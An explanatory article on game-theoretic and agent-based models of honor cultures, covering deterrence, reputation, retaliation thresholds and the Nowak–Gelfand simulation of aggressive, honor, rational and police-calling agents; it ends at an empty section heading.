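# Game-theoretic models of honor cultures where third-party enforcement is weak

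## What is an honor culture, and why does it puzzle game theorists?

An honor culture is a community in which a person's standing depends on being seen to answer insult or attack with force. Anthropologists have described such communities around the Mediterranean, in the Middle East and in Central Asia, and other scholars have applied the idea to the American South, prison gangs and the dueling aristocrats of Europe. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Honor cultures puzzle game theorists because people in them risk death over a remark or a cow, which looks self-defeating. Game theorists use models to study when this behavior could be worth the risk, and what happens to it once courts and police work.

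In 1964, the anthropologist J. K. Campbell described the Sarakatsani, a herding people of the Greek mountains. Moritz (2008) recounts in *A Critical Examination of Honor Cultures and Herding Societies in Africa* that each herder had to show he was able and ready to defend his animals, and did so by responding violently to insults. If he let an insult pass, others might suspect that he would let a theft pass too.

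A more lurid example in this literature is probably wrong. Linquist, in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, opens with the FulBe, cattle herders of northern Cameroon. He repeats a 1974 report by the anthropologist Paul Eguchi that a third of the prisoners in the town of Maroua were there for stabbing to death someone who had insulted their mother. Linquist took the passage from Moritz, who had cited Eguchi to disagree with him. In his own fieldwork, Moritz found no code that demanded such a response. He writes that a FulBe man loses honor by losing his temper and gains it by staying above the quarrel. The exception is cattle, which FulBe men defend fiercely and at once. Moritz still concludes that the FulBe have no honor culture, so fighting hard for one's herd is not enough to make one.

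### Honor, dignity and third parties

According to Moritz, the FulBe lack "reflexive honor", a term he takes from the anthropologist Frank Stewart. Under a code of reflexive honor, a man must counterattack when someone impugns his honor, or he loses it. In *Two of a Kind*, the philosophers Handfield and Thrasher (2019) similarly define a culture of honor as one where widely accepted norms sometimes require violence in defense of honorable status. They add that people in such cultures regain lost honor by an act of defiance, whereas in other settings they might apologize or make amends.

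On either definition the violence is an obligation, and the people who commit it may be well-behaved members of their community. Some evidence for this comes from *Culture, Social Organization, and Patterns of Violence* (Cohen, 1998), which examined argument-related killings by white men aged 15 to 39 in the United States. In the South and West, these killings were more common in counties where fewer people moved in and out. In the North, they were slightly less common in such counties. If honor violence were simply a breakdown of social order, the more stable southern and western counties should have had less of it.

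Handfield and Thrasher divide norms that require violence into revenge norms, which require it against outsiders who have wronged a person or his family, and purification norms, which require it against members of one's own group who have brought shame on the group. So-called honor killings of women fall under purification norms. The argument about theft that follows concerns revenge norms.

A dignity culture is a community in which others cannot take away a person's worth and people take disputes to authorities. An insult may be unpleasant, but it doesn't lower the target's standing. The authorities provide third-party enforcement, meaning punishment or compensation imposed by someone outside the dispute, such as a court or the police. Honor and dignity cultures are both idealizations, and real communities mix them.

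### The stolen cow

Suppose a cow is worth 10 to whoever ends up with it. The 10 is a payoff, a measure of how good an outcome is for a player, counting injuries and fear as well as property. A thief has taken the cow, and its owner can pursue the thief or let the cow go. If he pursues the thief, they fight. Each man has an even chance of keeping the cow and loses 8 in wounds and danger, so a fight is worth 10/2 − 8 = −3 to each. Letting the cow go is worth 0 to the owner, so if he cares only about his payoff, he lets it go. A thief who can work this out expects 10 from stealing and 0 from staying home, so he steals the cow and presumably returns to steal another.

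The numbers are invented, but the example has the structure of a sequential hawk-dove game, which Handfield and Thrasher use to model this problem. Hawk-dove is a standard model of a contest over something that two parties cannot share, where a "hawk" fights for it and a "dove" gives way. In the sequential version, one player moves first and the other responds. If v is the value of the prize and c is the harm a fight does to each side, Handfield and Thrasher find that whenever 2c is greater than v, the first player plays hawk and the second plays dove, which they call the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, so here the thief would not do better by staying home, nor the herder by fighting.

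Taken literally, that definition allows another equilibrium. If the herder's strategy is "fight whenever someone robs me", the thief's best reply is to stay home. The herder then never has to fight, so he has no reason to change his strategy. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because it rests on a threat that the herder would not want to carry out if he were robbed. The refinement that rules it out, called subgame perfection, requires every threat to be worth carrying out. But the herder does much better in the discarded equilibrium, where he keeps a cow worth 10 instead of ending up with nothing, and he can achieve it if the thief believes his threat.

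Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, call this the deterrence problem. To deter an attacker, a person must make him expect to lose by attacking, which is difficult when fighting back would do the defender more harm than giving up what is at stake. The economist Robert Frank proposed one solution in 1988, which is that anger makes the threat believable. As Linquist explains the idea, a man who cannot restrain himself is committed to retaliate whether or not he gains by it, and people who know this about him leave him alone. This works only if others can see his temper in advance, since a hidden temper exposes him to all the harm of fighting without deterring anyone.

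This is why insults matter. A person's response to an insult shows, at low stakes, how they would respond to a theft. Without that signal, answering an insult with force would look even less sensible than chasing a stolen cow, because an insult takes nothing of material value. Thrasher and Handfield cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta on prisons, where inmates test each newcomer with small violations or assaults to see whether he is a fighter or a passive victim.

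The community can also change the payoffs. Thrasher and Handfield quote an account of the Pathan tribes of Afghanistan in which a man who breaks the honor code finds it nearly impossible to function in tribal society, because everyone has a duty to ostracize him. In the cow example, suppose shame lowers the herder's payoff from letting the cow go by 4, to −4. Fighting is worth −3, so revenge is now in his self-interest even in a single encounter. But this leaves unexplained why his neighbors go to the trouble of shunning him. In the Pathan account they do it for the sake of their own honor, which may be true but is a little circular, because it explains why people uphold the code by appealing to the code itself.

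### The herding hypothesis

The best-known proposed explanation for why some places have honor cultures and others do not comes from *Culture of Honor*, in which the social psychologists Nisbett and Cohen (1996) compared herding peoples around the world with the American South. They argue that herders are especially vulnerable to theft. Thieves can lead livestock away, so a family can lose its whole livelihood in one night, whereas nobody can carry off a field. Herders also tend to live scattered over poor land, far from any court. With so much to lose and nobody to call for help, a herder has to rely on a reputation for violence to protect himself.

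According to *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996), the settlers of the South came mainly from herding economies on the fringes of Britain, where lawlessness and clan rule had lasted for centuries. On the American frontier they found law enforcement that was inadequate, corrupt or too far away. North Carolinians had a proverb that every man "should be sheriff on his own hearth". In the Old South, a man who let an affront pass without retaliating was admitting that he was, in the paper's phrase, an "easy mark".

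This explanation combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that a reputation for retaliation is worth having where wealth is easily stolen and the law is distant. The second is that herding is the usual cause of those conditions. The third is that migrants carried the resulting culture to the South, where it lasted after the herds were gone. Nisbett and Cohen themselves consider the claim about migrants the shakiest. In *A Matter of Respect*, a review of their book in Reason, the sociologist James D. Wright notes that they call the argument from herding origins "the weakest part of our thesis".

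The models mostly concern the claim about theft and law, which does not depend on herding. It can also apply to other portable property or to a street corner. Moritz counts inner-city Philadelphia as an honor culture without herds, and the reindeer-herding Saami as herders without an honor culture. He also points to an assumption that matters for every model of reputation, that the potential thief knows whom he is robbing. This is likely when the threat comes from neighbors, but much less likely when it comes from raiders of another ethnic group, as it does in most African herding societies.

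### Turning the story into a model

In the cow example the herder meets the thief only once, but a reputation helps him only in later encounters. Modelers describe how much the future matters with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period ahead is worth today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now, and the same payoff the year after is worth 8.1. Receiving 10 every year from next year on, indefinitely, is worth 90 to the herder today. If his discount factor is 0.2, because he expects to move away or die soon, the same stream is worth only 2.5, which is less than the 3 he would lose by fighting. Revenge can secure such a stream only if it changes what thieves expect.

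Selection, the process by which strategies that earn more are copied or reproduced more often, can produce the same result without anyone in these communities doing such calculations. Suppose some herders are hot-tempered for no particular reason and lose fewer animals because of it. If their neighbors imitate them, or if they raise more children who take after them, hot temper spreads. Linquist classifies evolutionary accounts of honor partly by whether genes, norms, or both are passed on. In one account he discusses, honor norms might spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help the people who hold them. The survival of an honor culture is therefore weak evidence that its norms benefit its members.

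It is weaker still because a culture can outlast its causes. Linquist distinguishes explanations of a culture's origin from explanations of its maintenance, and Cohen makes the same point about the South and West, where an honor culture may exist today for quite different reasons than it arose. An equilibrium primarily explains maintenance. The political-economy blog Broadstreet describes a game in which gossip spreads word of what people have done and a society of revenge is one possible equilibrium. Its members punish cheaters and cheat anyone who fails to punish, so a person who alone gives up revenge is cheated by the others. This explains why nobody stops taking revenge, but not how the practice began.

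Researchers build agent-based models, computer simulations of many individuals who follow simple rules and affect one another, when a population is too varied to analyze by hand. The psychologists Andrzej Nowak, Michele Gelfand and colleagues built one for honor. According to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, each agent follows one of four rules: attack those who seem weaker, always fight back, call the police, or fight back when stronger and surrender when weaker. The researchers then changed the conditions the agents faced. Simulations like this show what would follow from the rules the researchers chose, but finding out whether Greek shepherds or Texans follow those rules requires other evidence.

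### Three meanings of "functional"

Writers on honor often call it functional or adaptive, which can mean at least three things. One is that honor benefits the individual, as in the cow example, where a herder with a fearsome reputation may do better than a herder without one.

Retaliation can make sense for each individual but harm the group, or help the group at the individual's expense. Every man in a valley may be right to retaliate, given that all the others do, even though more of them die than would under effective law enforcement. In the other direction, Thrasher and Handfield point out that a family's reputation for revenge protects all its members, but the one who takes the revenge bears most of the risk, so he may end up worse off while his relatives benefit. They also claim that, at the level of the group, honor norms help to govern violence where no outside authority does. The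 norms could still do this poorly, and in *Two of a Kind* Thrasher and Handfield grant that norms can be "stupid, inefficient" and serve no useful purpose.

The third meaning is moral, though the vocabulary is misleading. The economists Enke, Falk and colleagues (2021) test the herding hypothesis on worldwide data in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*. The revised version, *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, describes the values that herding left behind as a "functional morality", meaning that they suited a way of making a living. Handfield and Thrasher also conclude that honor norms are a kind of morality, but they use the word descriptively, for codes that people live by, and leave open whether anyone ought to live by them.

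Some philosophers defend honor as good, including Tamler Sommers in *Why Honor Matters* (2018). A *Book Review* on the site GreaterWrong lists honor's attractions: a sense of purpose, solidarity, courage, hospitality, and a readiness to put the group's welfare above one's own. This defense is about how people should live, so a proof that retaliation is advantageous would neither support nor weaken it.

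## When does a reputation for retaliation pay for itself?

Chasing a cow thief pays only if it keeps enough later thieves away. An invented example shows how large that effect has to be.

### A worked condition

Suppose a herder loses L in every attack, and retaliating brings wounds and danger equivalent to a loss of C. The authorities restore a share q of what he loses in an attack, so his net loss is (1 − q)L. We can also interpret q as the effectiveness of authorities, the probability that police or courts act successfully when a victim calls on them, because recovering everything with probability q returns a share q of his losses on average. Herders with a reputation for being soft suffer a0 attacks per period, and known retaliators suffer a lower number, a1. A herder who fails to retaliate even once is permanently seen as soft.

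Someone has just robbed the herder. That loss is behind him, so he compares two futures. If he lets the theft pass, he pays nothing today and loses a0(1 − q)L in every later period. If he retaliates, he pays C today, and each later attack costs him the net loss plus another round of retaliation, which comes to a1((1 − q)L + C) per period. With a discount factor of d, a stream of 1 per period starting next period is worth d/(1 − d) today. Retaliation therefore pays when

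C < [d/(1 − d)] × [a0(1 − q)L − a1((1 − q)L + C)].

Let L be 10, C 20, a0 0.8, a1 0.1 and d 0.9, so that d/(1 − d) is 9. Without authorities, a soft herder loses 8 per period and a retaliator loses 3. The difference of 5 per period is worth 45 today, well above C, which is 20. If the authorities compensate victims for half of all losses, the soft herder loses 4 per period and the retaliator 2.5. The difference is then worth only 13.5 today, so the herder does better not to retaliate. Retaliation stops being worthwhile when q, the share of losses compensated, reaches about 0.40. In this example, the authorities can therefore make revenge unprofitable while victims still bear about 60 percent of their losses.

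The herder faces the same comparison after every attack, so if retaliation is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile each time. He would then want to carry out his threat, which was not true in the one-off cow example.

The table starts from the case without authorities and changes one number at a time.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Retaliation stops paying when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per attack (L) | 10 | below about 6 |
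| Cost of retaliating (C) | 20 | above about 33 |
| Attacks per period on the soft (a0) | 0.8 | below about 0.52 |
| Attacks per period on retaliators (a1) | 0.1 | above about 0.19 |
| Discount factor (d) | 0.9 | below 0.8 |
| Share of losses made good (q) | 0 | above about 0.40 |

The condition in the row for a1 is the hardest to meet. Even a reputation that cut attacks from 0.8 to 0.2 per period would not be worth building, because a retaliator loses 30 in each attack while a soft man loses 10, so the expected loss would fall only from 8 to 6 per period.

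The table also shows that a government can end revenge without compensating anybody. Patrols that keep thieves away from soft herders lower a0. Imprisoning avengers raises C, and the herder stops retaliating if C reaches 34. But he then loses 8 per period to thieves instead of 3, so a state that punishes revenge and does nothing about theft leaves him worse off than he would be with no state.

In this condition, L matters only because of future attacks, not because of today's loss. A man may therefore have as much reason to retaliate for an insult as for a theft, if onlookers would draw the same conclusion from either response.

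The assumption that one lapse permanently damages the herder's reputation matters a lot. If he could restore it with one later fight, he could ignore today's theft and repair the damage next time. The right side of the condition would then fall from 45 to about 23, and retaliation would still be worthwhile, but only barely.

### Who has to hear of it

So far, every potential attacker has known what the herder did. Suppose instead that only some hear of it, and that the rest take him for soft and attack him at the soft rate of 0.8. He must fight these attackers, losing 20 each time, or give up his reputation among those who know of it. With the same numbers and no authorities, retaliation is now worthwhile only if at least about 87 percent of potential attackers hear of it. If 80 percent hear, the right side of the condition is 7.2. Below about 76 percent it is negative, so the reputation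 would leave him worse off even if he lost nothing in the first act of revenge.

Whether retaliation is worthwhile also depends on what strangers assume about a man they know nothing about. If they presume that he will fight, they leave him alone whatever he has done, and retaliation is worthwhile once about 60 percent of potential attackers would hear of a failure to retaliate. On either assumption, most potential attackers must be able to hear how he responded. Moritz's point that raiders may not know whose cattle they are taking is therefore a more serious problem for the herding hypothesis.

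Some models don't require agents to earn a reputation for retaliation. In the simulation behind *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, any agent ready to fight when exploited is known to all the others as tough, even if it has never fought. Fights are rare in the simulation, so their reputation protects most violent agents without their having to fight. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is restrictive and proposes a version in which agents earn the reputation only by fighting.

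### When many people retaliate

The example also treats the attack rates as fixed, although they depend on what other herders do. Suppose thieves in a valley of 100 herders attempt 40 thefts per period and turn to soft herders when others become dangerous. If nobody retaliates, each herder suffers 0.4 thefts per period. A herder who retaliated alone would give up 20 for future safety worth 9, so he has no reason to start. If 50 herders retaliate, they suffer 5 thefts among them and the other 50 suffer 35, or 0.7 each. The future safety gained by retaliating is then worth 36 to anyone still deciding.

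The tipping point is about 29 retaliators, beyond which every herder wants to join them. Two valleys with the same herds and no law could therefore settle into opposite customs, and researchers who surveyed only herds and courts could not explain the difference. As retaliation spreads, the herders' average loss per period rises from 4 when nobody retaliates to 5 when half of them do, because retaliators make themselves safer by making their neighbors less safe.

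This depends on thieves moving on to herders who don't retaliate. If thieves stopped stealing instead, each retaliator would protect his neighbors as well as himself, and the remaining herders would have less reason to start retaliating.

Models of selection let this feedback determine how often people attack, instead of assuming a rate. *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (McElreath 2003) applies this approach to reputations in conflict. Linquist cites it as formal support for the herding hypothesis because it shows that reputation can have an important influence on fitness (survival and reproduction) under the conditions the hypothesis describes.

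### Bystanders who watch fights

Biologists have studied a closely related problem in animals. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports that animals from Siamese fighting fish to nightingales watch or listen to contests between others. In 2001 the biologist Rufus Johnstone added such bystanders to the hawk-dove game and found that their presence leads to more fighting.

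*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) restates his game and extends it to relatives. Here neither contestant moves first. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth v, and the loser suffers an injury of c. When two doves meet, chance decides who gets the prize. Some individuals always play hawk, some always play dove, and eavesdroppers play dove against an opponent that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost it. No one meets the same opponent twice, so a win is useful later only because other individuals know about it.

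Selection preserves hawks, doves and eavesdroppers whenever the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 10 and an injury does 20 in harm, a population without eavesdroppers is half hawks and half doves, and a quarter of contests turn into fights. With eavesdroppers, Baker and colleagues' formulas give 50 percent hawks, 40 percent eavesdroppers and 10 percent doves, and about 44 percent of contests turn into fights. The share of hawks is the same, but fights are more common because eavesdroppers replace most of the doves and attack anyone who has recently lost.

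Eavesdroppers avoid some fights by backing down from a hawk that won its last contest, which is the case about 69 percent of the time. But this makes each victory more valuable to the hawk, because winning brings the current prize and also deters the next eavesdropper. Eavesdroppers also fight each other. Although each eavesdropper uses public information sensibly, the population is worse off than it would be without that information, with an average payoff of about 0.6 per contest instead of 2.5.

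In one version of Baker and colleagues' model, the amount of fighting returns to what it was without eavesdroppers as eavesdroppers become worse at telling winners from losers. When opponents are closely enough related, doves replace all other strategies, because an individual who injures a relative harms copies of its own genes. This is consistent with revenge norms being aimed at outsiders, though clans have many other reasons to keep peace among their members.

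Johnstone's result depends on the odd assumption that all contestants fight equally well, so a win is pure luck and eavesdroppers defer to winners who are no more dangerous than anyone else. In *Social Eavesdropping*, Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007) let strength vary. In their model the stronger animal always wins, and fights between well-matched animals do the fighters more harm because it takes longer to find out which is stronger. They consider groups of three animals, all strong enough to be willing to fight a stranger. Two fight while the third watches, and the third then challenges the loser. Later contests depend on who has seen whom win.

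In this version eavesdropping always reduces fighting. An animal's victory is evidence of its strength, so weaker animals that saw it have good reason to avoid the winner. The effect disappears as differences in strength shrink to zero. This explains why the two models disagree. Applying either to a human community requires knowing how much a man's record reveals about what he would do in the next fight.

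Evidence from experiments with people favors the view that reputation reduces fighting, at least when the reputation is for fighting ability. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* describes an experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a variant of hawk-dove. When credible reputations for fighting ability could spread among players, conflict eventually declined and a dominance hierarchy formed. The paper's own experiment used one-shot encounters and signs of toughness that people had acquired outside the experiment, and its results were consistent with those findings.

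But a man who answers an insult can keep his honor even if he takes a beating, whereas Johnstone's eavesdroppers would single out the loser as their next victim. His neighbors learn from the beating that attacking him will lead to a fight, which can be enough to deter them even if they expect to win.

A man's neighbors may also learn less from his retaliation than they think. Thrasher and Handfield show this with a game that the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson devised in 1982 to explain why an established firm would start a ruinous price war against a newcomer. A challenger decides whether to attack an incumbent, who then fights or gives in. Most incumbents are weak and would rather give in, but a few are tough and prefer to fight, and the challenger cannot tell which kind he faces. The challenger gains b if the incumbent gives in and b − 1 if he fights, so he attacks only when he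 thinks the chance of a fight is below b. A weak incumbent who gives in reveals that he is weak and can expect a challenge at every later opportunity. If he fights, challengers still think he might be tough, so weak incumbents fight too, until few challenges remain. Thrasher and Handfield conclude that honor in this model is merely the status of not yet having been proven weak. That would explain why nearly everyone in an honor society seems honorable, and why people fall from honor into shame much more often than they climb back.

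### When learning a reputation costs something

In all these models, someone gets information about other people without effort. Berger and De Silva (2021) object in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* that earlier work on reputation-based deterrence, including *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (2011), made the same assumption. In real life someone has to ask around. This may take little effort, since joining in gossip is often enough, but even a little effort creates a difficulty. If every owner fights for his property, a thief has no reason to learn any particular owner's reputation. And if no thief ever learns it, an owner has no reason to keep it up.

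The game has an owner, who holds something worth v, and a passer-by, who can take it. If the passer-by takes it, the owner either yields or fights, and a fight leaves each of them with an expected loss of c. The passer-by can follow one of three rules: always respect the owner's property, always take it, or look up the owner's reputation, which lowers his payoff by a, and take only from the weak. An owner can fight with any probability from zero to one. In the simplest version, a passer-by who checks learns only whether the owner fought or yielded the last time someone took from him. The owner counts as tough if he fought and weak if he yielded.

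In one of their simulations, Berger and De Silva set v = 1, c = 1.5 and a = 0.1. Suppose for now that every owner either always fights or always yields. Checking saves a passer-by from fights, so it beats indiscriminate taking once more than about 7 percent of owners are fighters. It also lets him rob the yielders, so it beats indiscriminate respect as long as fewer than 90 percent are fighters. Between those limits, checking is the best rule. An owner who fights does 1.5 worse than one who yields when the passer-by always takes, and 1 better when the passer-by checks. Fighting is therefore better for the owner when checkers outnumber indiscriminate takers by more than 1.5 to 1.

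In a population that starts out mixed, takers are common at first and owners who yield do best. But owners vary so much that passers-by gain by checking their reputations, so checkers multiply. Once there are enough checkers, a tough reputation benefits owners, and owners who fight multiply too. When more than 90 percent of owners are fighters, checking no longer benefits passers-by on balance, and they leave other people's property alone without it. In the mathematical model, the checkers eventually disappear, although deterrence would never have evolved without them, so Berger and De Silva compare them to a catalyst.

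This deterrence isn't evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, which requires that rare newcomers with a different strategy always do worse than the residents. Only the state in which passers-by always take and owners always yield meets that standard. Where everyone respects property, an owner who would yield does just as well as one who would fight, because nobody challenges either of them, so yielders can accumulate unnoticed. But when fighters fall below 90 percent, checking becomes worthwhile again, and owners who fight then do better than those who yield. Berger and De Silva show that small disturbances of this kind die out, so deterrence lasts even though the exact mix of owners drifts.

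Berger and De Silva's simulations relax the assumption that people calculate well. Their 10,000 agents occasionally make mistakes or misread reputations, and they copy whichever strategy has made their 100 friends richest on average. With the values above, one run settled into a pattern where roughly 70 percent of passers-by always respected property and 20 percent checked, with a little taking and fighting. When the cost of fighting was low, deterrence failed and takers won. In the worked condition, by contrast, a higher cost of retaliating makes retaliation less attractive. The results differ because the cost in Berger and De Silva's game also falls on the attacker, so a low cost does little to deter him.

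Better information about owners makes deterrence worse. Suppose passers-by can use an owner's whole history to work out how often he fights. With v = 1 and c = 1.5, taking from an owner who fights 40 percent of the time yields nothing on average, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. An owner who fights slightly more often than that deters an informed thief as well as one who always fights, but fights less than half as often when attacked. So owners drift toward fighting 40 percent of the time. They become so alike that checking them is not worthwhile, and passers-by stop doing it and respect everyone. Owners who never fight then do best again, and thieves return to rob them. Deterrence collapsed in this way in a run where passers-by could see an owner's last 35 responses. As Berger and De Silva lengthened the record, owners' average payoffs fell slowly and then dropped suddenly.

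Berger and De Silva apply their result to informal property rights rather than to honor, but it suggests a reason for the severity of honor codes. If people judge a man by his latest response alone, he cannot save himself trouble by fighting only two times in five. A code under which a single unanswered insult brings disgrace has the same effect. But herders in a small community may know each other's histories going back decades, and deterrence breaks down in the model when people know such long histories. The result can apply to these herders only if they disregard most of what they know and judge each other by the latest lapse, as a strict code would require.

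A record of single acts can also mislead. An owner who has fought once keeps his reputation for toughness as long as passers-by check it before taking, because they leave him alone and he is never tested. Some owners with tough reputations would therefore yield if challenged. A taker who ignores reputations eventually exposes them, as would the small provocations prisoners use to test newcomers.

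### Reputations in the laboratory

All of this assumes that people avoid anyone known to hit back. The sociologist Stephen Benard tested whether they do, and whether people known for starting fights get the same protection. A model that records only toughness would treat the two groups alike, because both have shown they are willing to fight.

*The value of vengefulness* (Benard, 2015) reports a behavioral experiment that compared reputations for answering aggression with reputations for initiating it. Participants became more aggressive when they could earn a reputation for answering aggression, but not when they could earn one for initiating it. A reputation for answering aggression also deterred partners more effectively, and people took it as more convincing evidence of underlying competitive ability. One plausible reason is that an aggressor can choose weak victims, whereas a person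 who answers every challenge cannot choose the challengers. Participants' own competitive ability also affected how strongly they responded to the reputation systems.

In terms of the worked condition, retaliation lowers the rate of later attacks by more than unprovoked aggression does. This supports models in which others remember how a victim responded, and it fits ethnographic accounts of honor as an obligation to answer an attack. It is weaker evidence for the size of the effect outside the laboratory, where the blows are real and the condition requires a reputation to prevent most attacks before it is worthwhile.

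Aggression can also provoke people instead of deterring them. Which it does may depend on how much it costs people to increase their coercive capability, for instance by getting weapons. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?* reports two experiments testing the prediction that an aggressive partner deters people when this is expensive but not when it is cheap. The results matched the predictions at high and low costs but not at a medium cost. A fierce reputation may therefore be unreliable protection where anyone can buy a gun, because a rival who feels threatened can arm himself instead of backing down.

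## What happens when bullies, retaliators and people who call the police compete?

In a real community, attackers, retaliators and people who call the police affect how well the others do, and the number of each can change. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues (2016) simulated competition among these groups and varied how often the police come when called. Their main result is that retaliators almost disappear once the police come more than half the time. How much weight that threshold deserves depends on the model's rules.

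### The rules

The agents occupy a 100-by-100 grid. Each has links to the 48 agents within three rows and columns of it and, on average, to one agent elsewhere on the grid, much as people know their neighbors and a few people farther away.

The model starts with its agents split equally among four strategies. Aggressive agents attack those who seem weaker, honor agents always fight back, rational agents fight back only if they seem stronger than their attacker, and interest agents, whom Nowak and colleagues identify with dignity cultures, call the police. Each agent keeps its strategy for life. Despite the name, a rational agent can easily do worse than an honor agent.

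Each agent has a strength between 0 and 1, which combines its health and resources. It also has a reputation, which is what the others believe about its readiness to stand up to a challenge and win. Reputation starts out equal to strength, but the two soon diverge. Agents see each other's reputations but not strengths and base every decision on reputation, so an agent can become far more feared than its strength would justify.

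In each step of the simulation, every agent gets one chance to interact, on average. The program picks an agent and then one of its contacts. An aggressive agent attacks if the contact's reputation suggests that the contact is weaker, and an honor agent occasionally starts a fight too. If the target fights back, the winner is chosen at random, with odds that depend on the ratio of the two agents' strengths. Both lose strength, and the loser loses more.

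Strength recovers by 0.5 percent per step. An agent dies when its strength falls below a threshold, or at random from old age. A new agent takes its place and nearly always adopts the strategy of a random contact of the dead agent. Very rarely, the newcomer gets a random strategy instead, so no strategy disappears permanently.

Under these rules, agents have nothing to steal. An attacker gains reputation but no strength if the victim gives up, and ends up weaker after winning a fight. Aggression helps an agent only indirectly, by scaring off other attackers and by wearing down neighbors until they die and leave room for more aggressive agents. A strategy spreads because its followers outlive their neighbors, not because agents copy the strong more often than the weak.

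The simulation therefore leaves out the herder's problem of protecting his wealth, and it resembles a schoolyard or a prison more than a herding society. McElreath's earlier model is closer to the herding story in this respect. As Henrich (2021) describes it in *Game Theory in Cultural Evolution*, pairs of individuals who know each other's reputations imperfectly choose between fighting over a resource and splitting it, and the value of the resource helps determine whether an honor culture develops.

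### One encounter

Nowak and colleagues rank the consequences of each response by size. In *ABM of Honor Culture*, a program with the same four types of agent, Zia gives the consequences specific values, which makes an encounter easier to follow. Suppose an aggressive agent with a strength and reputation of 0.70 attacks an agent with a strength and reputation of 0.60.

| What the target does | Target's strength | Target's reputation | Attacker's strength | Attacker's reputation |
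|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the attack) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fights and loses | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.705 |
| Fights and wins | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gives up | 0.595 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Calls, and the police come | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calls, and nobody comes | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last row understates how badly the caller does. In Nowak and colleagues' version, an agent whose call goes unanswered also loses a lot of strength, and its attacker gains even more reputation than it would from a surrender.

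Suppose a second aggressive agent then arrives, with a reputation of 0.61. Before the first attack, it would have attacked the target whatever the target's strategy. Now it leaves an honor agent alone, because even an honor agent that lost has a reputation of 0.62. It still attacks an agent that gave up or called the police, although the beaten honor agent is physically the weakest of the possible targets. A target gains reputation by resisting, win or lose, because Nowak and colleagues treat enduring a fight with a stronger opponent as a sign of courage.

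With Zia's numbers, a target loses six times as much strength if it fights and loses as if it gives up, and four times as much if it fights and wins. A target that always fights therefore saves strength only if its reputation reduces attacks below a threshold between a sixth and a quarter of the number that an agent that gives up would suffer.

A reputation cannot do this in Zia's program, because aggressive agents choose victims without looking at reputations. The stronger agent also wins every fight, so a weak honor agent can never win by chance. Zia's program therefore doesn't replicate Nowak and colleagues' model, although it has the same types of agents.

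### What the simulations produced

Nowak and colleagues varied the effectiveness of authorities and the toughness of the environment, meaning the strength an agent needs to survive. Effectiveness ranged from 0 to 100 percent, although they think no real police force could exceed 90 percent. Toughness ranged from 5 to 60 percent. A typical agent starts with a strength a little above 0.37, so a threshold of 40 percent kills roughly half the population in the first step. Nowak and colleagues interpret these deaths as child mortality. They chose the toughness range partly because United Nations figures show that up to half of children die before adulthood in the countries with the weakest health care.

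The simulation ran ten times for each of 5,500 combinations of the two conditions, a total of 55,000 runs of 50,000 steps each. The published percentages are averages over the last 30,000 steps, by which time the initial mix of strategies no longer affected the results.

Honor agents survived where the police were ineffective, even in very tough environments. Once police effectiveness passed 50 percent, very few remained, even in mild environments. Aggressive agents did well or badly under the same conditions as honor agents. Where the police were effective, interest and rational agents took over the grid.

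Toughness mattered less than the police did, but this is little evidence against the idea that scarcity breeds honor. In the model, toughness only makes every loss of strength more dangerous. It doesn't give anyone a reason to steal or make property more valuable, so it differs from scarcity as writers on herding understand it.

When the police were ineffective, the mix of agents swung widely over time, which the averages don't show. Nowak and colleagues describe one run in detail, with effectiveness at 5 percent and toughness at 25 percent. A cluster of aggressive agents formed in one corner of the grid and grew. Two more clusters joined it, and aggressive agents came to dominate most of the grid. Small groups of honor agents then appeared along the borders of these clusters and pushed inward. When they had nearly eliminated the aggressive agents, pockets of rational agents grew among the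 honor agents and replaced most of them. With few honor agents left, a new aggressive cluster appeared in a different part of the grid. Interest agents increased a little while there were few aggressive agents but never became numerous.

The 30,000 steps usually contained at least seven such cycles, so a cycle took about 4,300 steps or fewer. The model doesn't specify how many years a step represents. But if human communities behaved like this, two towns with equally bad police could have very different amounts of honor violence because they were at different points in the cycle. A researcher who visited each town once would probably look for the explanation in the towns' histories or economies.

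When Nowak and colleagues removed honor agents from the model, only aggressive agents survived where the police were weak. Where the police were better, aggressive agents still died out, and only interest and rational agents remained. Nowak and colleagues conclude that honor agents are critical for stopping aggression where authorities are weak, and that honor cultures can restrain aggression that nothing else would control.

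This conclusion is about the number of aggressive agents, since the results are shares of the population following each strategy. A count of fights or deaths might look different. Honor agents never back down, so a grid full of them could have few bullies and still be dangerous whenever a fight starts. *Honor in the Wild* (Windzio and Baier, 2023) argues more pessimistically that the peace honor produces is momentary and easily turns into escalation.

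In another set of runs, honor agents kept the reputation they were born with, whatever they did. They could not survive under any conditions, and aggressive agents took over wherever the police were weak. This confirms that honor agents owe their success to reputation, not to a hidden advantage in fighting. The rules make this result largely predictable, because every fight still harmed these honor agents and no longer brought them any benefit. In Nowak and colleagues' description, only the honor agents' reputations were frozen, so aggressive agents could still become more feared with every victory.

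### Predator and prey, or rock-paper-scissors?

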